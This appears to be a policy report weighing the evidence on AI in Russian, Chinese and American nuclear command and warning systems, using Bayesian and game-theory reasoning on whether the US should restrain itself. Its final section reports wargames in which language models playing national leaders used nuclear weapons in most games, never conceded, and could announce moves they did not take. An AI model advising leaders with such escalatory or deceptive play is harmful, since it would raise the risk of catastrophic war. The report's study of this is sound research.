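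The optimists' reasoning looks weaker since Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in 2024. Kristensen and colleagues list the conditions under which Russia says it could use nuclear weapons. One is "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies. Another is reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or other aerospace weapons have taken off en masse and crossed the border. The second is harder to establish because a ballistic missile follows a predictable arc, while drones and cruise missiles fly low, turn, and may arrive alongside decoys. Software that classifies such a raid would be supplying the data on which this condition depends. The doctrine permits but does not require a nuclear response, and Kristensen and colleagues find it unclear whether the military has changed its plans.

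If Russia or China adds AI to its early-warning radars, that is little evidence about the other's radars, although people often discuss the two countries together. In 2019 Putin said that Russia would help China build a strategic early-warning system. However, *The Nuclear Dimension in Russia-China Strategic Partnership* (Baev, 2026) finds no material sign of advanced cooperation and notes that China's new radars do not resemble Russia's Voronezh type.

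### Poseidon

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to a coastal target. Putin presented it in 2018 among a group of unusual new weapons, and Russia tested it in October 2025, within days of testing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Based on reports in the earlier CNA study, McDonnell and colleagues judge that Russia is almost certainly pursuing AI-enabled guidance and navigation for these novel weapons. The claim that Poseidon uses AI still comes from outside analysts.

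Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so nobody can steer Poseidon through a long voyage at depth, and it has to hold a course and avoid obstacles by itself. Inertial navigation and preset routes could do much of this without machine learning. A trained model would be more useful if Poseidon had to recognize the seabed or evade hunters its designers had not anticipated.

People would still decide whether to launch the vehicle, but the time between launch and detonation would be unusually long. Even at 100 kilometers an hour, faster than any crewed submarine, it would take almost three days to travel 7,000 kilometers, and a war could end in that time. If the vehicle cannot receive messages, a president could not stop it, and if it can, its software must distinguish a genuine recall order from one forged by an enemy. Public information does not show which arrangement Russia has chosen. A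 rule that only requires humans to authorize nuclear use would not solve this problem.

### Command systems and the war in Ukraine

Russia may be able to use the war in Ukraine to test conventional command software that could later reach its nuclear forces. In the years before the war, it was developing what McDonnell and colleagues describe as a system of systems that would use AI to manage battlefield information. Public sources do not show that this software carries nuclear orders, or that any AI command tool has moved from the Ukrainian front into nuclear command. The documented overlap between conventional and nuclear forces is in weapons, headquarters and sensors.

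Russia has struck Ukraine with missiles that can carry conventional or nuclear warheads or that have a separate nuclear version, including the Iskander, Kalibr, Kinzhal and Kh-101. Debris photographed in early 2026 confirmed that it has also used the nuclear-capable 9M729 cruise missile. Any targeting software adopted for these weapons would be used in units that could have a nuclear role. However, Kristensen and colleagues have seen no indication that Russia normally keeps nuclear warheads on its shorter-range launchers. Before those launchers could fire nuclear weapons, someone would have to order the warheads out of storage, and conventional targeting software does not control that step.

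The sensors are a more immediate concern. Baev reports that Ukrainian drones and missiles have hit several of Russia's strategic radar facilities. The 2024 doctrine allows a nuclear response to actions that disable critical military infrastructure and so disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate. Russia has not responded that way to the radar strikes. But a warning network with damaged stations has fewer independent sources to compare, which makes an automated assessment more tempting but less reliable.

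Newer evidence on all these systems is scarce, partly because of the war. Baev observes that official information has shrunk and censorship of expert debate has tightened. CNA's evidence on Russian AI ends in 2022, and much of it is older. The 2026 sources contain detailed reporting on missiles, silos and radars but much less on the software.

### Why Russia wants automation

Russian strategists worry that the United States could destroy much of their arsenal in a first strike and intercept what survived. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russian leaders have long been convinced that American missile defense is a real future risk to their ability to retaliate. The Golden Dome program, which would greatly expand those defenses, gives them further reason to think so. According to McDonnell and colleagues, Russian concerns about AI include its use in American missile defenses, in satellites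 that could track road-mobile missiles, and in swarms of uncrewed vehicles that could destroy command posts. One Russian military thinker they cite expects autonomous systems to change anti-submarine warfare dramatically, which would put Russia's sea-based missiles at risk as well.

Russian officials often promise "mirror measures", meaning like-for-like responses to a rival's actions. Russia's investment in military AI fits this pattern. Saltini finds that Russia recognizes the risks but sees the investment as necessary because other countries are spending heavily in search of military superiority. By December 2021, General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, was naming AI as one element of the strategic balance.

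This reasoning coexists with considerable caution. McDonnell and colleagues find that Russian military writers know that AI's abilities fall short of the hype, and worry that an enemy could attack through it or that design errors could damage their own forces. These writers insist on human involvement, especially in nuclear operations. Saltini also reports agreement on human involvement, but finds that the extent of human control in Russian systems is still debated.

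### Does Russia have more reason to automate than the United States?

The argument that Russia's use of AI undermines the case for US restraint starts from Russia's fear that an American attack would leave it unable to retaliate. McDonnell and colleagues write that Russia has automated nuclear operations mainly to preserve a secure second strike against the United States, whereas American goals center on giving the president more time and destroying enemy nuclear forces more effectively. Saltini adds that because Russia worries about attacks on its command network, it cares especially about keeping the network working after one. Perimeter reflects this concern. But Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the Rocket Forces' main staff, warned in the Interfax-AVN report that American missiles in Europe would force Russia to abandon retaliation for a doctrine of pre-emptive attack, so he evidently did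 not think Perimeter had solved the problem.

Fear of decapitation (the killing of the leadership in a first strike) is a strong reason to automate the routing and transmission of orders, a decent reason to speed up warning, and a poor reason to let software decide whether to launch. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 704 of Russia's deployed warheads are on submarine missiles, and Russia has finished replacing the Soviet-era missiles in its mobile land-based divisions. Forces that can hide or move give Russia some ability to retaliate, but a leader still has to reach them through ruined communications. If the leaders are dead, a crew in a hardened bunker can make the decision, so software doesn't have to.

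Political control is also a reason for Russia to avoid automated launch. Analysts believe that only Putin, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff hold the briefcases that can authorize nuclear use, and that one of the other two must co-sign an order from Putin. A ruler who keeps authority among so few people has little obvious interest in sharing it with a program. Saltini recounts that the Soviet Union and the United States both learned from false alarms that people had to verify what automated warning systems reported.

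Russia's commercial AI sector has lost talent and investment because of Western sanctions and the war, although Saltini notes that the state can keep funding military projects it considers critical. Other parts of the nuclear program are running late. The Sarmat heavy missile, due in 2018, first flew successfully in April 2022 and had no other known successful flight until May 2026. Delays like these could slow the adoption of AI in nuclear command. Worse, they could also tempt Moscow to make up for weak hardware with software it has not tested properly.

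The comparison therefore holds for communications and, with less confidence, for warning. For launch authority, Russia's motives support at most a fallback for when all the top leaders are dead, and the Soviet Union built such a fallback with people in it. American planners could still misjudge how Moscow sees such a system. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026), a case study of Russia, argues that nuclear powers understand deterrence differently and that AI could therefore increase the risk of misperception between them. Perimeter has already been misunderstood in this way without any AI. Yarynich described it as a safeguard meant to let Soviet leaders wait, but it is known abroad as a doomsday machine.

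## How much the reports can prove, and the same test applied to the United States

A Chinese journal article about AI in missile warning is some evidence that China is bringing AI into nuclear command, but specialists write about many things that no military builds. Evidence of a trained model in use at a Chinese warning center would be much stronger. Open sources on China and Russia contain plenty of discussion of such systems but almost no evidence that either country is using them.

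### A ladder of evidence

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest and places the main findings about the two countries beside them.

| Kind of evidence | What it establishes | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Specialists are thinking about a use | Many articles, often about American systems | Articles on fault-finding, warning and command |
| Official strategy or statement | Leaders want something | A 2025 white paper that names early warning and command and control as aims | Putin's 2020 instruction to keep upgrading nuclear command |
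| Procurement notice | A military body has ordered a product | 2020 contracts for image analysis, cyber defense and satellite software | A 2015 press release about translation software for the Moscow command center |
| Fielded platform with AI | The product is in service somewhere | Jilin-1 imaging satellites | Probably modeling software in the Moscow center and video surveillance at bases |
| Confirmed NC3 component | AI performs a task in nuclear command | None confirmed | None confirmed (Perimeter follows fixed rules) |
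| Change in launch authority | A machine can order a launch | None reported | None confirmed (a crew decides in the better-documented account of Perimeter) |

The ladder's order is only a rule of thumb, since testimony from the commander responsible for a nuclear network can be stronger evidence than a vague purchase order. But the ladder makes it easier to notice when someone has moved from a low rung to a high one without evidence for those between.

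Chinese contracts are easy to misread this way. Saalman lists many of them, mostly taken from a 2021 study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In November 2020, the former Strategic Support Force reportedly hired a company called EverSec to supply an AI platform for cyber threat sensing and early warning. The "early warning" here is of attacks on computer networks, not nuclear attacks. The PLA's Ground Force gave a contract to 4Paradigm, which advertises a machine-learning platform for decision-making, but the Ground Force may have ordered something else. It also doesn't operate China's nuclear missiles.

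Some findings come closer to nuclear command but are still low on the ladder. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly developed AI that predicts the course of hypersonic glide vehicles. Saalman mentions this while discussing how AI could help China's own glide vehicles maneuver, but predicting a glide vehicle's course is mainly useful to the side trying to detect or intercept it, so the work is more relevant to missile warning than its place in her survey suggests. It is still research, and the press account of it relies on the researchers' own claims. The China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, began work as early as 2015 on deep learning to recognize targets and on sensors that combine data from several radars. Nobody has shown that China uses such software to merge missile-warning data.

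Wording can also make a finding seem stronger than it is. Saalman's summary lists the H-6N and H-20 bombers among the systems into which China has integrated such functions, but the body of her survey says only that they "may have some level of AI inclusion".

People tend to assume that what is true of Russia's command center in Moscow is also true of the nuclear staff inside it, or that Perimeter uses machine learning because it is automated.

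### Exaggeration and secrecy

Manufacturers and the press have reasons to make a weapon sound advanced. One promotional-sounding media account that Saalman quotes credits China's Jiutian drone with quantum-encrypted communications, hydrogen propulsion, AI swarm control and "supermaterial stealth design". Readers may learn little even from a claim with a number in it. Jilin-1's software reportedly identifies small objects with 95 percent precision. In machine learning, precision is the share of a program's detections that are correct. It doesn't measure how many objects the program missed, and for missile warning, missed objects matter as well as false detections.

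Writers also use "AI" for older or unrelated technology, including when they describe American forces. Saalman's examples of AI on the B-52 bomber include a transportable communications unit whose described features (a 5G network, cloud computing, a satellite link and hardening against electromagnetic pulses) don't require a trained model.

Rivals also exaggerate each other's strength. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) recalls the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans believed that the Soviet Union had pulled far ahead. Neither gap existed. AI is harder to count than bombers, so the same mistake is easier to make.

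Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it hides real programs. The same commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests for proposals, which found none for using AI in nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence because the sample is large and shows what the PLA wanted to buy. But the study covers only requests the PLA chose to publish, and a military is unlikely to advertise for help with its most secret decisions. "Nuclear decisions" is also a narrow category. A request for software to filter infrared satellite data could look like ordinary image processing, even if the software was later used for missile warning.

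### How much one piece of evidence should change a belief

Bayes' rule makes these judgments more exact. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration and are not estimates about China.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.30 probability that China uses machine learning in a critical NC3 function, such as confirming a missile alert. The odds are 0.30 divided by 0.70, or about 0.43. To update them, the analyst needs a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Then:

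new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

new probability = new odds ÷ (1 + new odds)

Now a Chinese journal publishes an article on AI in missile warning. The analyst puts the chance of such an article at 60 percent if China had integrated AI in this way and 50 percent if it had not, because Chinese specialists read about American programs and would write about the subject anyway. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the odds rise only to about 0.51 and the probability to about 0.34.

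Suppose that, instead of finding the article, the analyst confirms that a Chinese warning unit has acquired a machine-learning tool for tracking missiles. If the chance of such an acquisition was 50 percent with integration and 10 percent without it, the ratio is 5. The odds rise from 0.43 to about 2.14 and the probability to about 0.68, a large change that still leaves almost one chance in three that the claim is false. The unit might use the tool only for training, or the tool might not work, which is a realistic possibility given the corruption in Chinese arms procurement.

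Counting repeated reports as separate evidence can badly distort the result. If the analyst found ten articles and gave each a ratio of 1.2, the probability would reach about 0.73, higher than after the confirmed acquisition. But if all ten drew on the same American program or the same press release, together they would be little stronger as evidence than one article. Anyone who uses CNA's table of Russian AI faces this problem, because five of its entries rely on the same news article.

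The result also depends on the analyst's initial estimate of the probability of integration. After the same confirmed acquisition, an analyst who began at 0.10 would end at about 0.36, and one who began at 0.60 would end at about 0.88. Two careful people can therefore read the same document and disagree about China. The United States would also have to decide how probable integration must be before it changes its own policy, and that depends on the consequences of a policy change as well as the evidence.

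Finding nothing is also evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a program if one existed. If a secret program would leave a public trace only 10 percent of the time, and a trace would never appear without a program, then the lack of a trace has a likelihood ratio of 0.9. The analyst who began at 0.30 would move down only to about 0.28. One should treat the 9,000 requests in roughly the same way.

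### Shanahan and Kimball

Two Arms Control Association articles seem to contradict each other. In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. In September 2026, Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries "are racing to integrate AI tools" into their conventional systems and their nuclear command and control.

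Shanahan and Kimball differ largely because they count different things as integration. Shanahan denies only direct integration. In his next sentence he calls indirect integration, into systems adjacent to the nuclear ones, "all but certain". He also expects AI will probably enter NC3 itself over the next decade. Kimball writes more broadly of tools that process more information more quickly, and does not distinguish a tool inside NC3 from one whose output reaches it. For example, a program might sort satellite images for a conventional headquarters, which then sends its assessment to the officers advising the president. Kimball's description could reasonably include that program, while Shanahan would call it indirect integration.

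The dates of the two articles explain less of the difference between them, although AI develops quickly and military plans may have changed in the year between them. Kimball cites no source for his claim about the three militaries, and Saalman's survey, which appeared between the two articles, does not confirm an AI component in Chinese or American NC3. The order of the claims doesn't suggest a trend either, because participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, which came before both articles, thought AI was already in NC3.

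Definitions do not fully justify Shanahan's "no evidence" statement when it is applied to the United States. He quotes testimony that General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, gave to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. Cotton said that the command would use AI to speed up decision-making and that AI would remain subordinate to humans. Shanahan joins these two points with an ellipsis. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes the passage in full, including an omitted sentence about opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture". That sentence is evidence of American interest in direct integration, and it was public six months before Shanahan wrote. He could reply that "nuclear systems architecture" is vague and might refer to something other than NC3, but "no evidence" would still be too strong.

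Kimball's claim is too strong in a different way. "Racing" implies that all three countries are moving fast, but the published record cannot establish the speed of any Chinese or Russian program inside nuclear command. His claim is best supported for conventional systems in all three countries and for stated American intentions.

### The United States on the same ladder

American official statements are much more explicit than anything comparable from China or Russia. Cotton's testimony deserves particular weight because the commander of STRATCOM also leads the NC3 enterprise, the organizations that run and modernize the network. His use of the word "gap" suggests that in March 2025 the command wanted more AI in its nuclear systems than it had. Hays takes the testimony as a sign of growing momentum toward putting AI into NC3.

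Cotton had already said in October 2024 that superiority in AI allows "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). He also insisted on a human decision in the loop. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes a stronger claim by his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, who said that the nation that first fully and responsibly harnesses AI for tasks including sensing, planning and command and control will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage".

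Modernizing NC3 makes AI easier to adopt because machine-learning models need digital data. Hays explains that many NC3 components were built with analog technology and that the United States is only now updating them to digital, though a digital radio or computer is not itself AI. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Correll listed NC3 modernization and the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the things the Pentagon is doing at the same time. His list alone doesn't show that the AI is going into NC3.

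According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (H.R. 3838)*, the House Armed Services Committee told the secretary of defense to report by 31 December 2025 on plans for integrating AI into nuclear command and control operations. The request suggests that members thought such plans might exist, but it isn't evidence of a fielded system. The committee used more definite language when it asked for a briefing on generative AI for planning missile defense missions aboard Navy ships, where it referred to a program to develop and deploy the technology.

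Saalman's survey contains the most specific leads on American use of AI in NC3. She reports that the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists potential uses of AI in a very-low-frequency receiver, terminals for aircrews and the voice conferencing system used by the president and other national leaders. All three are parts of NC3, and leaders would use the conferencing system to discuss an attack. The Center lists only potential uses, but Saalman's summary includes the aircrew terminal among areas where AI "may have been and are being integrated". That wording overstates the American evidence, much as it does the evidence on Chinese bombers.

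The evidence of AI in American weapons varies by system. Saalman finds indications that the B-52 uses AI in maintenance, intelligence-gathering, decision-making and communications, and infers that the B-2 probably does too because it needs similar capabilities. She finds no explicit mention of AI on the Trident submarine missile. The Minuteman III, America's land-based intercontinental missile, has a sophisticated navigation system, but it does not learn or adapt as an AI system would. An AI-piloted experimental drone has flown in formation with the F-15E, which can carry nuclear weapons, but that test had no connection with an order to use a nuclear weapon.

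The evidence for AI use is stronger at the laboratories that maintain the warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses AI to help model and simulate the stockpile. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, and that it would work with Microsoft to put one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Some of this work concerns nuclear weapons security. The laboratories' use of AI might change how the United States designs or maintains warheads, but it gives software no role in deciding whether to use them.

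NORAD's Pathfinder is closer to a nuclear decision. If trained models help merge its sensor data and the results reach the officers who assess missile alerts, the United States uses AI in nuclear warning in a way nobody has documented in China or Russia.

There is no evidence that the United States has changed launch authority. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use. Saalman considers the promise's status unclear because the Trump administration did not issue a new review in 2025, but she notes that the administration has not explicitly overturned the old one.

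### What an analyst in Beijing or Moscow would conclude

A Chinese or Russian analyst could build an alarming case almost entirely from American public documents. The commander of STRATCOM told the Senate that he wanted AI in nuclear systems, and his successor said that whichever country uses AI first would have an existential advantage. The Air Force was considering AI for the president's conference calls, and a congressional committee was asking to see the plans. Cotton's remark about integrating conventional and nuclear capabilities would especially worry a country that fears a conventional attack on its missiles. The analyst might well conclude that the United States is leading a race and that its talk of human control is meant to slow its rivals down.

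That conclusion would skip steps in the evidence, as many American conclusions about China do. Statements of intent do not establish that AI is inside the conferencing system, and nothing in the public record suggests that a machine can order an American launch. But the analyst would have better evidence of American intent than Americans have of Chinese or Russian intent. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is integrating AI into nuclear command could be destabilizing, and American officials contribute to that perception whenever they promote the technology.

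Some of the difference is due to American openness. Commanders testify in public, Congress requires reports, and defense companies advertise their contracts, so strong evidence is easier to find about the United States. A longer list of American AI projects therefore does not prove that the United States has integrated more AI. Saalman finds that technical, media and industry reports cover the two countries' weapons more evenly than official papers cover their command systems. China's command system might contain more AI than America's without producing a comparable public record.

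Because the United States is more open, a lack of reports is also stronger evidence there that nothing has happened. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that giving software a role in American launch authority would become public 80 percent of the time. An analyst who began with a 0.30 probability that this had happened, and found no trace of it, should lower that probability to about 0.08. For China, with a 10 percent chance of discovery, finding no trace would lower it only to about 0.28. Beijing therefore has more reason to believe American assurances about launch authority than Washington has to believe Chinese ones. The advantage is smaller for decision support, because the details are classified in the United States too and a model that filters alerts could enter service without a public change of policy.

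The argument against restraint begins with the claim that Russia and China are integrating AI into their command systems. Public evidence supports the same claim about the United States at least as well. Yet the United States has pursued AI for its nuclear forces while promising to keep humans in control of nuclear use, so a country can adopt AI for some functions and accept a limit on others. Integration alone therefore does not show that Russia or China will refuse limits. To show that they will, an advocate would need evidence of refusal itself, or a reason why adoption implies refusal in those two countries but not in the United States.

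## How a rival's use of AI changes what the United States gains from restraint

Even if Russia and China would accept limits on AI in nuclear command, their use of it in the meantime could leave the United States worse off for showing restraint. How much worse off depends on what a state gains by being the only one to use AI for some function, what it loses by being the only one without it, and how much the AI raises the risk of an accident. A simple game from economics represents each of these three quantities separately.

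### A two-state game

Two states each choose, for one function such as missile warning, either to restrain themselves or to integrate AI. A state that integrates alone gains an advantage, *a*. A state that restrains alone suffers a disadvantage, *b*. Each state that integrates adds an accident cost, *c*, and both states pay it, because a nuclear war that began with one side's mistake would hit both. The payoffs to the United States are:

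| | Rival restrains | Rival integrates |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 0 | −b − c |
| United States integrates | a − c | −2c |

When both integrate, neither has an edge, so only the accident costs of the two systems remain.

If the rival restrains, the United States does better by integrating AI only when *a* is greater than *c*. If the rival integrates, accidents in the rival's system can harm the United States whether or not it integrates too. That harm doesn't affect the choice, so integrating is better only when *b* is greater than *c*. A dangerous Chinese or Russian system is therefore bad for the United States, but the danger alone is not a reason for the United States to build one too.

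The following numbers are invented, and *c* is 3 throughout. Suppose first that *a* is 1 and *b* is 2. If the rival shows restraint, the United States gets 0 from restraint and −2 from integration. If the rival integrates, the United States gets −5 from restraint and −6 from integration. Restraint gives the better result in both cases, so the United States should choose it even without knowing what the rival is doing.

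Now suppose that *a* and *b* are both 5. A state that integrates AI gets 2 instead of 0 if its rival shows restraint, and −6 instead of −8 if its rival also integrates. Both states therefore integrate and end up at −6, although each would have 0 if neither had integrated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A verified agreement would be worth 6, or 2*c*, to each state. These numbers count against unilateral restraint but strongly support talks.

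Finally, suppose that *a* is 1 and *b* is 5. Restraint is better against a rival that restrains (0 against −2), and integration is better against one that integrates (−6 against −8). The United States wants to match its rival but may not know what the rival has done. If *p* is the probability that the rival integrates, then:

expected payoff of restraint = −p(b + c)

expected payoff of integration = (1 − p)(a − c) − 2pc

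Restraint is better when *p* is below (c − a) ÷ (b − a), which is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

The imaginary analyst who read a Chinese journal article on AI in missile warning ended with a probability of 0.34. At that level restraint gives −2.72 and integration −3.36, so the United States should hold back. The analyst who confirmed that a warning unit had acquired a machine-learning tool ended at 0.68, where restraint gives −5.44 and integration −4.72. On these payoffs, only the acquisition should change American policy. But if *c* were 4 instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 0.75 and restraint would be better even after the acquisition, so a modest error about accident risk can matter as much as good intelligence about China.

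A rival's adoption of AI changes the best American choice only when *c* lies between *a* and *b*. Otherwise, the best American choice is the same whether or not the rival adopts AI.

The game treats the two states alike, although Russia's fear of decapitation may give it more to gain from automation. It also assumes that the losses from accidents in the two systems add up. AI Frontiers points out that opposing military AI systems will probably meet for the first time in a real crisis, with unpredictable results. If their interaction lowered each side's payoff by a further 3, then with *a* at 1 and *b* at 5 the payoff when both integrate would fall to −9. Restraint alone would give −8, so the United States would do better to show restraint even against a rival that had integrated AI. The value of *c* could also be negative if AI prevented more accidents than it caused.

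*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, lists three factors that determine how risky a use of AI is: the role of humans, the extent to which the AI becomes a single point of failure, and the balance between offense and defense. The first two mostly affect *c*, and the third mostly affects *a* and *b*. All three vary by function, so the United States and China could be in a prisoner's dilemma over ship-hunting software while each would do better to keep AI out of launch orders.

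### Launch authority

A machine with launch authority would be useful mainly if an attack killed the people who could order retaliation or left them no time to do it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) quotes two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI because hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond. Their argument depends on the weapons that rivals can fire, so it would be just as strong if neither Russia nor China had any AI in its command system.

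Edelman (2026), a former US under secretary of defense for policy, takes decapitation equally seriously in *The Three-Body Problem* and considers it the only plausible way to win a nuclear war. He notes that China appears to have tested a glide vehicle launched from a partial orbit in 2021, and that Russia might detonate a nuclear weapon in space to disable American satellites, including those used for warning. His remedies are better radars and satellites, airborne command posts, and regular exercises that prepare senior officials to keep the government running. All of these help people survive and give the order, so a machine could add less the better they work.

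In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control with Russia, recalls proposing in 2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials found the proposal odd and asked why anyone would use AI that way. They evidently thought *a* was close to zero.

An accident, by contrast, could do enormous harm. Suppose that American sensors record 1,000 ambiguous events a year, such as rocket tests and large fires, and that a model misclassifies 0.1 percent of them as attacks. It would produce one false alarm a year on average, and if it could launch missiles, the first false alarm would start a nuclear war. If a real attack had a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year and the model always detected it, only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

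When people check the alarms, the risk depends on how well they do it. If officers catch 99 of every 100 false alarms, the chance that at least one gets past them in ten years is about 10 percent. If they come to trust the software and catch only 90, the chance is about 63 percent.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, believed the computer was wrong and did not report the warning up the chain of command. If the Soviet Union had automated that step, no officer could have withheld the false warning. No plausible military advantage outweighs losing this human check, so the United States should keep launch authority in human hands even if a rival does not.

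### Automated threats as a means of coercion

Automated launch might still help a state that wanted to frighten others. Strategists compare some nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can win, provided the other driver can still swerve. Handing the launch decision to a machine is similar, because the machine will carry out a suicidal threat that a person might abandon.

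Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Participants first read a vague warning, then an explicit nuclear threat. The explicit threat either leaves the decision to Putin or says that Russian AI will launch a nuclear weapon automatically if sensors detect such an attack. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

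In a September 2023 survey of 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points compared with the threat under Putin's control. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line was 20 percent with automation and 10.9 percent without it. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but no longer had a statistically significant effect on respondents' willingness to defy the threat.

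In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz presented both threats to 117 members of Parliament. The MPs thought the chance of Russian nuclear use was about 39 percent whether or not a machine controlled the launch. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down from a machine.

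This is modest evidence of a coercive gain, and it is weakest for the people closest to a real decision. The scenario also removed the doubt real governments would have about whether Russia had actually switched the system on. Making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. In the first survey, the share of people who thought nuclear use was likely rose from 35 percent after the vague warning to 56 percent after an explicit nuclear threat, which a leader can make without AI. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that any state adopt automated launch, and they suggest international agreements to limit it.

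If the coercive gain is real, a rival's adoption of AI strengthens the case for American restraint. Suppose *a*, the gain from being the only state with an automated threat, is 5, *b* is 1, and *c* is still 3. Against a rival that has already automated, the United States gets −6 from integration and −4 from restraint. Once Russia has committed itself to an automated threat, the United States only makes nuclear war more likely by doing the same.

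With the same numbers, the United States would be tempted to automate first, since integrating AI gives it a payoff of 2 against a rival that shows restraint. This holds only if the gain from coercion is larger than the harm from accidents, which is hard to believe after the false-alarm example. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that threatened governments could instead publicly declare that they will not back down, but warn that this could also escalate a crisis.

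### Missile warning

Warning is a harder case than launch because AI might make it safer. McGuire wants AI throughout NC3, as long as the president keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons, and he expects it to greatly improve early warning and detection. In the game's terms, he claims that *c* is negative for warning. Suppose that existing software mistakes 0.2 percent of the 1,000 events for attacks and a trained model mistakes 0.1 percent. The model would cut false alarms from two a year to one, and restraint would keep the worse system in place. The United States should then adopt the model whatever China does, and hope that Chinese warning improves too.

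However, a model can be more accurate on each sensor's data and still make the American system more dangerous, because the system relies on different kinds of sensor failing independently. If satellites and radars each independently misjudged 0.1 percent of 1,000 events a year, both would be wrong about the same event about once in 1,000 years. If a single model processed both data streams with the same error rate, and one in 20 of its errors affected both, a false alarm with apparent confirmation would occur about once every 20 years.

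In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina considers several ways AI might stabilize deterrence, including better warning. She argues that they all depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals rarely have. Her argument is strong for AI that two states would use together, for instance to verify a treaty. It is weaker for warning, because an American sensor can become more accurate whether or not Russia and the United States trust each other.

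Zatsepina's concern about inadvertent escalation is more relevant to warning. She means cases in which a system works as intended but misinterprets the other side's actions. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the Soviets fed it selective data that confirmed their existing beliefs about American aggression. Its bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviets put nuclear forces on higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

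Rivals affect the value of AI in warning mainly by reducing the time leaders have to decide. AI Frontiers argues that hypersonic glide weapons can maneuver around sensors and cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. If AI shortened the assessment of an attack from four minutes to one, leaders would have 29 minutes left instead of 26 for a weapon that lands 30 minutes after detection, a gain of about 12 percent. For a weapon that lands after eight minutes, they would have seven instead of four, a gain of 75 percent. The disadvantage of going without AI, *b*, is therefore much larger when warning time is short.

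But *c* also increases, because officers who have less time will catch fewer mistakes. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who expects military planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when timelines are extremely short. Those are also the conditions in which they could check it least. The United States cannot decide whether to put AI into its warning system from the speed of enemy weapons alone. It would also need to test whether the software finds attacks sooner without creating errors that its officers cannot detect.

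### Decision support and the King's College London simulations

Software that advises leaders can cause harm even if its data are correct. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current AI could overwhelm leaders with information, amplify their blind spots and speed up escalation. A simulation from King's College London offers some evidence of the advice that language models, the technology behind chatbots, might give.

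Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally turning into a more extreme one, and only the player responsible knew that this was unintended.

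At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), and a player threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. King's College London's summary gives the 95 percent figure for nuclear threats, but Payne gives it for actual tactical use. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because the accident rule escalated a lesser nuclear action. The players never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

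In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use 17 percent of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 percent of its matches. A missile warning imposes a far tighter deadline than an ordinary planning exercise does, so officials who tested such a model only in calm conditions could badly underestimate *c*.

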